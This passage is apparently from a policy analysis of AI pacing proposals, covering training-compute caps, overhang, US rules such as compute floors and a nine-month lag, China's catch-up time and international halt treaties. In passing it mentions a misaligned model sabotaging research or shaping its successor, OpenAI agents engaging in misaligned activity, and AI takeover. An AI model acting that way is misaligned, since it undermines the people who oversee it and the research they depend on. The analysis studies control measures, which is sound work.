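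Both of these caps are far stricter than the one in the letter, which would have allowed any number of experiments as long as no single run went beyond roughly GPT-4's size. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computing power, though, the number of operations rose about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. They would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so a cap near the frontier would leave most of this research unrestricted.

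Inferring what would have happened if computing power had been scarce is harder. Past researchers used whatever they had. Some could have managed with less by running smaller experiments or abandoning bad ideas sooner, so the count may exaggerate what a cap would have prevented. But it leaves out failed experiments, unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI, and much of the later work that showed which methods still worked in large models. The experiments in the Transformer paper used little computing power, but it took much larger ones to find out how good the design was.

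The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Half the list would have survived, but if a few innovations account for most of the progress, the share of progress that would have survived could be much more or less than half.

### What small experiments miss

There is evidence that a few innovations matter much more than the rest, and that they matter most in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

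Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360× from all the innovations they included. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a correction to how developers divided computing power between larger models and more data. In small models, all the innovations they considered gave a combined gain of less than 100×.

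A low cap could therefore slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Researchers might overlook a method because it helps little in the models they are allowed to train, and even a known method would yield only part of its potential benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates from the same research that if each training run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017 to 2025, software efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the Transformer.

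These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, from experiments with at most 10¹⁸ operations to training runs with 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training. Patel and Han found a twelvefold gain from better data in small models, so at least some progress of that kind could continue under a low cap.

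Other methods lose value as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had often claimed that such alternatives doubled training speed. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Researchers who could train only small models might collect many improvements that later turned out to be worth little in larger ones.

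In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found that results from small models can be useful or misleading, depending on the method tested. Methods they expected to work at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and gave roughly no net gain in the larger ones. They conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

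Researchers could also learn more from small experiments than they usually do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame many of these experiments' failures on poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model adjusts. They used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the results of larger ones. They found no reliable pattern when they tried 16 combinations of settings at each size, but their predictions were accurate when they tried 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so even this many trials are practical.

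Lourie and colleagues then used their method to work out where certain layers belong in a Transformer, a question that had taken the field years to settle. But they tested their predictions only up to 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further. A cap would give researchers a strong reason to experiment this carefully, and AI agents that can run hundreds of trials make such experiments easier.

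Scale-dependence is a good reason to expect a very low cap to slow research, but a weaker one for a cap near the frontier. Under a cap equal to GPT-4's training compute, researchers could test a method with about 20 million times the 10¹⁸ operations in Forethought's calculation. They would miss only methods that become useful with more compute than that.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how capable a model can be with less training compute than GPT-4. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about an eleventh of the chip time of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's estimate of Llama's training compute therefore suggests that V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of GPT-4's total. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little compute. A permanent cap at GPT-4's training compute would therefore have allowed R1, although R1 was much better at mathematics than GPT-4. A ban on anything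 "more powerful than GPT-4", taken literally, would have prohibited it. However, DeepSeek had OpenAI's o1 to follow, and OpenAI probably built o1 on a model that would have exceeded the cap.

### What a lasting cap would delay

Suppose that with today's methods, a dangerous capability would need a training run 100 times larger than the cap allows. Without a cap, developers would reach it through larger runs and better methods together. Under a cap, they would have to wait until better methods alone had cut the required run size by a factor of 100.

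The table assumes that frontier training compute would otherwise grow 5× a year. Its first row uses Epoch AI's best guess for the growth of software efficiency. The other two rows use Forethought's doubling times of 7 and 13 months, which correspond to about 3.3× and 1.9× a year.

| Growth of software efficiency | Arrival without a cap | Arrival with a cap | Milestone delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year in both cases | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
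| 3.3× a year in both cases | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.3× without a cap, 1.9× with one | 1.6 years | 7.2 years | 5.5 years |

The same cap could delay the capability by less than a year or by more than five. Scale-dependence makes the largest difference, but the last row applies only if the cap slows research as much as Forethought's very low cap would have. The first two rows are more plausible for a cap near the frontier.

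These delays also depend on the cap staying in place. Many critics of the 2023 letter worried more about what would follow the cap than about the months under it.

### The overhang argument

The argument goes like this:

1. The cap holds the largest training runs at a fixed size.
2. Meanwhile, chips and better methods accumulate.
3. The cap ends suddenly.
4. Developers put the extra chips and methods into much larger runs.
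5. Capability jumps, and people have less time to find and fix problems at each level along the way.

Alexander applies this to a six-month pause that slows algorithmic progress only slightly and hardware progress not at all. Companies then rush to use six months of improvements as soon as the pause ends. Gradual progress lets people debug fairly simple systems before they face much stronger ones, so a short pause that replaces it with a jump may leave the world worse off.

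Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, had longer ones in mind. Even while the cap holds, better hardware makes existing models more useful by letting them do more work on each problem. Countries outside the pause also catch up, which puts pressure on governments to lift it quickly. Belrose therefore doubts that they would manage a gradual exit, and fears a takeoff too fast for safety researchers to follow. (Belrose also argues that they need capable models to study.)

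Computing power does accumulate, mostly because companies spend more and only in small part because chips get cheaper. Barnett estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3× a year, or 14% in six months. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3× a year, or about 1.8× in six months. Alexander's version relies on better chips, so it understates how much computing power would build up if spending continued and overstates it if spending stopped.

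Fewer unused methods accumulate under a cap than the argument suggests. If developers stop training altogether, they save up every new method for later, but under a cap they can use new methods straight away in the runs they are still allowed. They miss only the additional gain that some methods would bring in larger models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap therefore works better while it lasts, but the jump after it ends is also larger.

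A one-year cap at the size of today's largest training runs would keep developers from increasing training compute fivefold. By the arithmetic used earlier for China's lag, this would delay the frontier by about five months if software efficiency rises 10× a year, and by about eight months if it doubles each year. If developers caught up completely after the cap ended, they would gain those five to eight months of progress all at once.

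### What decides the size of the jump

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Impacts analysis of overhang, breaks the problem into four questions:

- Would developers catch up after a cap, or only resume their old pace?
- Would the cap end suddenly?
- How does AI progress feed back into further progress?
- How much worse is a delay followed by rapid progress than steady progress?

A cap leads to a jump only if it ends suddenly (or developers evade it) and they can then catch up.

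On the first question, he asks how well a run of 10²⁸ operations would go if a company tried it now instead of in a few years. The company would do better if it had completed a run of 10²⁷ a year earlier and learned from its problems. Having enough chips doesn't replace that experience, so a complete catch-up is unlikely.

OpenAI's recent history is the closest thing to a test of such a cap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used only three times the training compute of GPT-4, although nearly two years had passed. If gw is right about a stall in pretraining, the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 looks like catching up, but broader measures of capability showed no matching jump. There may also have been less to catch up on, because reasoning models had already sped up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration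 from April 2024. The episode is stronger evidence that research gets around a limit on pretraining than that a large jump follows when the limit ends.

Feedback also makes a full catch-up less likely. More capable AI brings in revenue, attracts investment and talent, and speeds up research. A cap that holds back capability weakens all of these effects, so when it ends, developers have less money, talent and research to build on than they would have had without it.

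Whether the cap ends suddenly depends mostly on politics. It could expire on a fixed date, as the letter's six-month pause might have. A court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a foreign rival's success. Past experiments can't show how likely these events are, but the designers of a cap can at least avoid setting a fixed date when all limits disappear.

A jump in capability does the most harm near very dangerous levels, because that is where safety researchers most need time. Alexander prefers a pause just before dangerous AI to one in 2023 for the same reason. But a late cap also creates an overhang, and the jump when it ended would start from a more dangerous level.

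### Three ways to limit the jump

The simplest option is to raise the cap gradually. Suppose that after a one-year cap, developers could immediately make their training runs five times larger. If the government spreads that increase over the following year, on top of the usual fivefold growth, training compute grows 25× in the year. That is still much faster than normal, but developers and regulators can examine models at several sizes on the way. Spreading the increase over three years would slow growth to about 8.5× a year. Belrose's worry about political pressure applies here, because a long schedule gives a government many opportunities to abandon it.

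A cap might also reduce the number of chips that companies buy. If they can't train larger models, they have less reason to build larger data centres, and investors may hold back. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because companies want most of their chips for experiments and for serving a fast-growing number of users. Those chips would stay in use under a cap, and developers could move many of them to training when it ended. Weaker demand would probably shrink the overhang without removing it.

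The third possibility is a cap that never fully ends. In an email that Alexander published with his review, Stein-Perlman describes a cap that lasts until developers reach advanced AI through better methods and the limited growth in training that the government allows, so they never use all the accumulated chips in one run. But the cap has to hold for years while the unused capacity keeps growing. Stein-Perlman worries that the United States would see China catching up and lift the cap early. Developers could then make the jump that the policy was supposed to prevent, with China closer behind. An international agreement could remove that reason for lifting the cap, but if the agreement collapsed, there would be the same overhang.

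## National limits on AI research in the United States

A cap on training runs weakens as researchers find better methods, so a government that wants a longer delay has to limit research too. In July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for the possibility of such limits. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people had signed it by early August, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

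Fist and colleagues read the letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good answer to the danger. The signatories didn't argue for any of these claims in detail or say what rule they wanted. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Opponents therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't follow.

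The AI Futures Project published four tentative options in early August, after about a week of work. The letter had asked for an international effort, but the project began with rules for American companies because the US government can impose them almost immediately and without another country's consent, though some might need a vote in Congress. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods.

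### Four rules and what they leave running

| Rule | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stop on capability research | Frontier training and experiments | Service to customers, and research that needs no chips |
| Compute floors of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most capability research | Capability research on the remaining 5% |
| A nine-month lag | Use of newer models in AI research | Training, experiments, and research with older models |
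| A cap on assessed risk | Work that would take a company over the limit | Any work that fits within it |

The stop is the simplest limit to enforce. The government would require companies to use their computing power only to serve customers and to leave any surplus idle. Researchers could still think about new methods and find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company that saw the stop coming could generate training data beforehand. But nobody could train a frontier model or test an idea on a large scale, so a year's stop would delay a company's progress by close to a full year.

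The stop would also take chips away from the company's own safety researchers, because a regulator can't easily tell a safety experiment from one that improves capabilities. Outside researchers could still study the existing models as paying customers. The AI Futures Project sees the stop as a temporary measure until the government has a rule under which training can resume.

The compute floors let some capability research continue. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, illustrates how much with an imaginary company that uses 66% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. The floors would cut the share for capability research 13-fold, to about 5%, and nearly quadruple the share for customers. The project expects safety research to improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would,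 so it models the floors as if 10% remained for capability research, which is closer to a sevenfold cut.

To keep companies from passing off capability research as safety work, the project would make them publish the code and results. A company that used its safety allowance to make its models stronger would then be paying for research that every competitor could use. But publication could also make the safety work worse, because companies wouldn't want to reveal their best designs in published experiments, and results from older or simplified systems may be less relevant. The project would start with a safety floor of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the floor once the rule seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

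A safety floor alone does not necessarily delay new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while moving it from capability research delays them. Under the project's proposal, the 70% floor for customers means the extra computing power for safety must come from capability research, so the two floors together cause the delay.

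The customer floor has loopholes too. A company could have an outside firm use its models to produce training data and then buy the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The project would have companies agree to do neither and would place auditors inside them to check.

The nine-month lag limits AI labour rather than computing power. Companies could train new models and run as many experiments as they liked, but only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could help with the research. Customers would probably get each new model before the company's researchers could use it in their work, so society would have time to react before that model sped up work on the next one. A misaligned model would also have no chance to sabotage research or shape its successor until nine months after it finished training. Enforcing the lag is harder than counting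 chips, since auditors have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would make that decision harder.

Under the fourth rule, several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The company could do capability research as fast as it liked, provided the weighted average of their estimates stayed below a limit, such as 1% a month. It could lower its estimated risk, and so move faster, by choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving.

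The 1% monthly limit comes from an example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and three companies together run a 40% risk. At 1% a month each, three companies reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. If the limit stretched takeoff to two and a half years, the same monthly rate would bring the total risk to about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% over that longer period would require a monthly limit of around 0.6%.

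### When the extra months come

Two rules can delay the end of takeoff by the same amount but give safety researchers very different conditions to work in. Suppose AI research goes through four stages, and the model a company finishes at the end of each stage doubles the speed of research. At full speed, the stages take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. A limit on the share of computing power slows every stage by the same factor. Under the nine-month lag, the company has to use the best model that is at least nine months old. The table compares the lag with a compute limit that causes the same total delay.

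| Stage | Full speed | Constant compute share | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 13.1 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 6.5 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 3.3 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 | 1 month | 1.6 months | 4 months |
| Total | 15 months | 24.5 months | 24.5 months |

Each rule adds 9.5 months. The compute limit adds more than half of that in the first stage and less than two months in the last two stages combined. The lag adds nothing in the first stage, because the company has no better model to wait for, but adds 5.5 months in the last two.

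This happens because progress speeds up over time. A constant factor adds the most time to the early stages, which were already long. A nine-month lag slows progress most late in takeoff, when AI advances a lot in nine months. The AI Futures Project's simulations show the same pattern: progress under the lag is faster than under the floors at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones.

If takeoff turns out to be slow, the lag has little effect, which the project considers an advantage. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose a rule that they expect would hardly slow anything down.

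The example probably overstates the lag's benefit somewhat, because it assumes that all the acceleration comes from better AI researchers. If part of it comes from faster chips or larger experiments, the lag does not affect that part.

### From risk limits to compute caps

In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run cap on assessed risk would work better than the floors or the lag. Assessors could let companies move quickly while the risk was low and hold them back as it rose, so more of the added time would come late. The cap was also the only one of the four rules that would reward a company for making its systems safer.

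By November the project had changed its mind. Lifland, responding to Amodei's essay, disagrees with him about blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities, and prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for capability research. The project had by then published a post called *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.)

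Shorter forecasts probably explain part of the change. In August, team members' median dates for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November 10, all of them expected full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Even the team member with the shortest forecast had previously given full automation only a 50% chance before 2029.

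The project had already warned that a risk cap would take longer to prepare than the other rules. The cap needs assessors competent enough to estimate a danger that nobody has measured and able to resist companies that want a lower estimate. It also leaves more to judgment, so a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, and a limit on it can apply equally to every frontier company.

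Larsen and Dean propose that companies first publish how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Capability research would then be capped at 15% of that power. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress they expect when AI systems take over AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

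A rough calculation gives a similar delay. For the company that now spends 66% on capabilities, a 15% cap is a 4.4-fold cut. The formula from the chip-shortage case, with b = 1 and the same estimate of how much research depends on experiments, gives progress about 2.8 times slower. If the explosion was due six or seven months after the cap took effect, it would arrive about a year late. The delay depends heavily on when the explosion was due. A cap that took effect only two months beforehand would delay it by about four to seven months. The higher figure applies if progress slows by the full factor of 4.4, as it does right after a cut.

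The cap also loosens with time, because it limits the share of computing power that can go to capability research, and the total keeps growing. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4× a year. If its computing power grew equally fast, about 13 months into the cap it would have as much for capability research as on the day before the cap began. That would still be far less than without the cap, but to hold research at a fixed level, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage.

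Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another argument for limiting computing power. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips contribute to the acceleration too. Tadepalli uses a simple formula:

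rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Once the extra chips are accounted for, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. In this formula, a 4.4-fold cut in research compute roughly halves the speed of software progress even if labour stays the same. The cut would also reduce labour, because AI researchers run on the same chips. A lag reduces the quality of AI labour but doesn't affect the chips available for experiments.

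These limits won't work if companies can hide how much computing power they use for research. In the longer version of the proposal, which has the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log every job that runs on their chips and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, perhaps publishing the totals every two weeks. They admit that this basic method wouldn't withstand a determined effort to cheat. A company could run research on someone else's chips or label it as something harmless, and could do some of this without meaning to deceive anyone. They argue that with further checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using the legal limit of 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed.

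The project still sees value in lags, and elifland and romeo would ideally combine them with a cap.

### A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants Congress to require a shorter lag. A company that finished a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Amodei wants to prevent a situation in which each model builds the next with no human intervention or understanding.

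Lifland estimates that such a law would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and top-expert-dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. The delay grows between the two milestones for the reason shown in the four-stage example. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models that are significantly better.

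Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The longer wait is 4.3 times as long but causes only 3.4 times as much delay, probably because a company that is already moving more slowly has fewer improvements waiting to be used. If the same pattern held for the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggested in August, superintelligence would be delayed by about 15 months. Nine months is well beyond the range Gould and Bostock tested, so this figure is only a guide.

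The extrapolation still helps show how far apart the proposals are. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. Gould and Bostock point out that 60 days falls far short of that. On this extrapolation, a one-year delay would require a wait of about seven months, and a two-year delay would require about 16 months. Lifland supports the 60-to-90-day rule but wants a longer wait.

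Safety researchers would have two or three months to work with each new model during the wait, instead of the two weeks under Anthropic's own rule.

### Would China need a year to catch up?

How long the United States can keep any of these rules depends largely on China. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American research halted, because it would have less to copy. Domestic rules could therefore provide an extra year or so at most, unless China also slowed down. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again.

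If China would take a year to close a six-month lead, its progress would have to fall to half its present speed. Nobody has measured how far it would fall. The table shows how much this slowdown matters, first if American companies halt completely and then if they continue at a third of their old speed, which is about what a 15% cap would cause.

| Chinese speed once the US slows | Catch-up time if the US halts | Catch-up time if the US continues at a third of its speed |
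|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 months | 9 months |
| Three quarters | 8 months | 14 months |
| Half | 12 months | 36 months |

The 36-month figure is too optimistic. If American companies are still making progress, Chinese companies still have some new work to copy, so they would slow down less than in a complete halt.

Even if American research halted, Chinese developers would probably slow down only gradually. American models would stay on sale, and a rule that reserved all computing power for serving customers could give Chinese companies more opportunity to distill them. An American model that was six months ahead would remain useful for distillation until Chinese models had nearly caught up. Chinese developers would lose new American discoveries, but they could still benefit from older ones that hadn't yet reached them.

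By contrast, the November rule on rented chips and better defences against distillation slow Chinese companies whatever happens in the United States. By the earlier calculation, a tenfold gap in computing power would put a follower 7 to 12 months behind without distillation. A year is therefore plausible, but it is at the top of that range, and a government that counted on it would be taking a risk. If the lead is only four months, China would catch up in eight months even at half speed.

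Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* against focusing on a lead of a few months, because an American company that used up its lead could pull ahead again. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models.

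Whether it could keep its limits at that point without falling far behind depends on how strict they were. Suppose the Chinese company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example. Under a 15% cap, the American company would have about 80% as much computing power for capability research as its rival. Under the August floors, it would have about half as much, even counting the benefit from safety research. Once the two were level, China would gain slowly under the cap and much faster under the floors.

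A government-run Chinese project could also pool chips from several companies. If American companies kept competing separately, each would have an advantage of less than 3.5 to 1 over that project. Parrack treats this as a serious objection to relying on computing power.

Leicht doubts that pausing is wise if it means resuming later from a worse position, though he is more favorable to adjusting the pace. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China. The figures suggest that the advantage is large enough for a delay of a few months, but they don't support the United States slowing down alone for several years. Lifland expects that many years would be needed to make the risk very small.

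### Slowing down to protect the lead

The AI Futures Project also suggests that slowing down could lengthen the American lead. The companies' security can't yet keep out a determined government, so a company that races to superhuman AI may have it stolen soon afterwards. If the company slowed its research and hurried to improve its security, it might reach superhuman AI later but prevent others from stealing it.

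A simple example shows how much security would have to improve. Suppose the lead is six months, a slowdown uses up three of them, and a theft eliminates any remaining lead. If the chance of theft at full speed is 70%, racing preserves 1.8 months of lead on average. The slowdown preserves more only if it reduces the chance of theft below 40%. If the chance of theft at full speed is only 20%, no improvement in security could make up for losing half the lead.

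The claim is strongest if theft is very likely now and companies can prevent it fairly quickly. The evidence for the first condition is good, but there is less for the second. Parrack notes that the companies aren't on course to protect themselves against a foreign government and would probably need official help. Chips freed up by a compute cap can be used to search software for flaws, but security also takes skilled staff and well-guarded buildings. A government that wanted a longer lead would have to require better security directly, whichever limit on research it chose.

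Theft also matters less if computing power decides who stays ahead. China would still need chips to run a model whose weights it stole, and with nine times as many chips as China, the United States could still run far more copies. But China might need only a modest number of copies for a cyberattack.

Parrack adds that a steadier pace may slow development only a little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. The time saved by avoiding such accidents could make up for a modest slowdown, but not for a rule meant to delay development by a year.

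### Preparing now and slowing later

The Institute for Progress wants the government to prepare to slow AI research, but not to slow it yet. Fist and colleagues propose an "if-then" rule. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If companies exceeded a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as helping more people use existing AI or studying how to make further automation safer and society more resilient. Research below the thresholds would continue, and capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

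They now argue against slowing down partly because more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures. They also say there is little evidence that AI progress is speeding up. In August, Anthropic's tests suggested that its latest models were improving faster than the old trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. Even full automation of AI research might only keep the present trend going if data or computing power ran short. AI systems might also improve mainly at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and less at messier work. And a new regulator could misuse its powers, for example by concentrating control in a few companies.

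But Fist and colleagues also see a danger in waiting unprepared. After a serious accident, voters may demand immediate action, and politicians could adopt a crude measure, such as the ban on new AI data centres that some members of Congress have proposed. Such a ban would slow research and also deprive people of new computing power for other uses.

They therefore recommend 23 measures that they think would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be fairly harmless. Congress would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. CAISI and industry would develop ways to verify how companies use their chips, and would arrange construction of a data centre that outsiders could check in full. Other measures would strengthen chip controls, protect model weights from theft, and start work with China on guidelines for rapid gains in capability.

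In August the AI Futures Project wanted some of the same preparation, but it also recommended trying out a safety floor of 5–20% immediately. The two groups differ more over disclosure. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their computing power, but don't want a law requiring it. A 15% cap can't work if disclosure is voluntary, because nobody can enforce it on a company that keeps its figures private.

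The evidence for acceleration has grown stronger since August. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI, which weakens the argument that automation may not matter much. Tadepalli's correction reduces the share attributed to AI but doesn't eliminate the acceleration. The danger from this acceleration is still harder to measure, so that part of the argument for waiting still holds.

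An if-then rule also needs enough time between the threshold and the danger. Fist and colleagues cited a METR forecast in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would leave several years to choose thresholds and build an agency. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there may be only months. The AI Futures Project warned in August that if a government waits for a milestone, companies may pass more dangerous ones before everybody agrees that the first was reached. Lower thresholds would help, but companies would already have crossed any that were low enough to leave sufficient time.

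In August, the project's members disagreed about whether aggressive limits were a good idea yet. Lifland now wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

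## An international halt that covers chips and research

American limits on AI research can last about a year before Chinese companies catch up, unless China slows down too. Two detailed proposals would have both countries slow down together. They would limit chips and research as well as training, so that developers can't make up for smaller training runs with better methods.

The stricter proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett. It is meant to stop general AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario built around a US–Chinese deal called Plan A. Under Plan A, AI keeps improving until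 it matches the best human minds, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this course but doesn't predict it.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No runs above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Chips | At most 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites | Nearly all chips in data centres that both countries audit |
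| Research on better methods | Banned if it advances general AI or undermines verification | Allowed, but without a rapid automated loop |
| Publication | Little left to publish | Developers publish their frontier research |
| Length | Until it is safe to continue, possibly decades | Until about 2040 |
| What still advances | Uses of existing models, specialized AI, small training runs | AI up to the ceiling, and its uses |

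### Why the draft treaty bans research

The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. It would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, whereas a cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed it. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training compute it would take to produce a dangerous system.

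The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to finish a training run of 10²² operations and about five years to finish one of 10²⁴. A group within the chip limit can therefore do the small runs that the treaty leaves unmonitored, but can't realistically do a banned one.

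Better methods would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After a little over four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in 18 days what would take them five years with today's methods. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, that improvement would take two years. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. A single discovery could also bring years of progress at once, as the Transformer did, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

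Chip limits can't stop this research by themselves. By Barnett's count, researchers could have developed about half of 36 pretraining innovations with eight H100s or fewer, and the treaty lets anyone keep twice that many without monitoring. Governments would therefore also have to watch people, by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

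Existing AI would become more useful even though nobody could train a better general model. Companies could still run existing models and build products on them, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Chip plants would keep producing, so people could run more copies of a model or let each copy work longer on a problem. More efficient ways of running models would have the same effect, unless the coalition treated them as restricted research.

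In their November 2025 draft treaty, Scher and colleagues wanted to halt development before AI could substantially automate its own research, because such AI could find methods that compensate for limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which requires much more intrusive inspection. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that substantial automation has at least begun. A treaty signed today would probably need the controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

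### How Plan A lets AI advance

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post from July 2026 by a contributor to the scenario, describes the deal. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because few companies can design or make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. All of these chips then go to licensed sites, where each country can send auditors to check what the other is doing.

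From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models at these sites. Both governments raise the capability ceiling at the same time, and people everywhere can use the resulting AI. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human geniuses. They then keep these systems under heavy guard and use them to work out how to align superintelligence. The plan allows roughly ten years for this, although in the scenario they finish by about 2040.

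Plan A slows algorithmic progress without banning most research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, says that frontier training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Publishing this information would give companies less reason to race for a secret advantage, and outsiders could more easily spot dangerous practices. The deal would also limit how fast companies put new computing power into use. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes governments auctioning permits for the new computing power.

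The project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid 1.5% of its chips, a secret effort using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The formula from the chip-shortage case gives a similar answer. With b = 1, an effort with 1.5% of a country's chips would need about 19 years to make the progress that one with all of them would make in a year.

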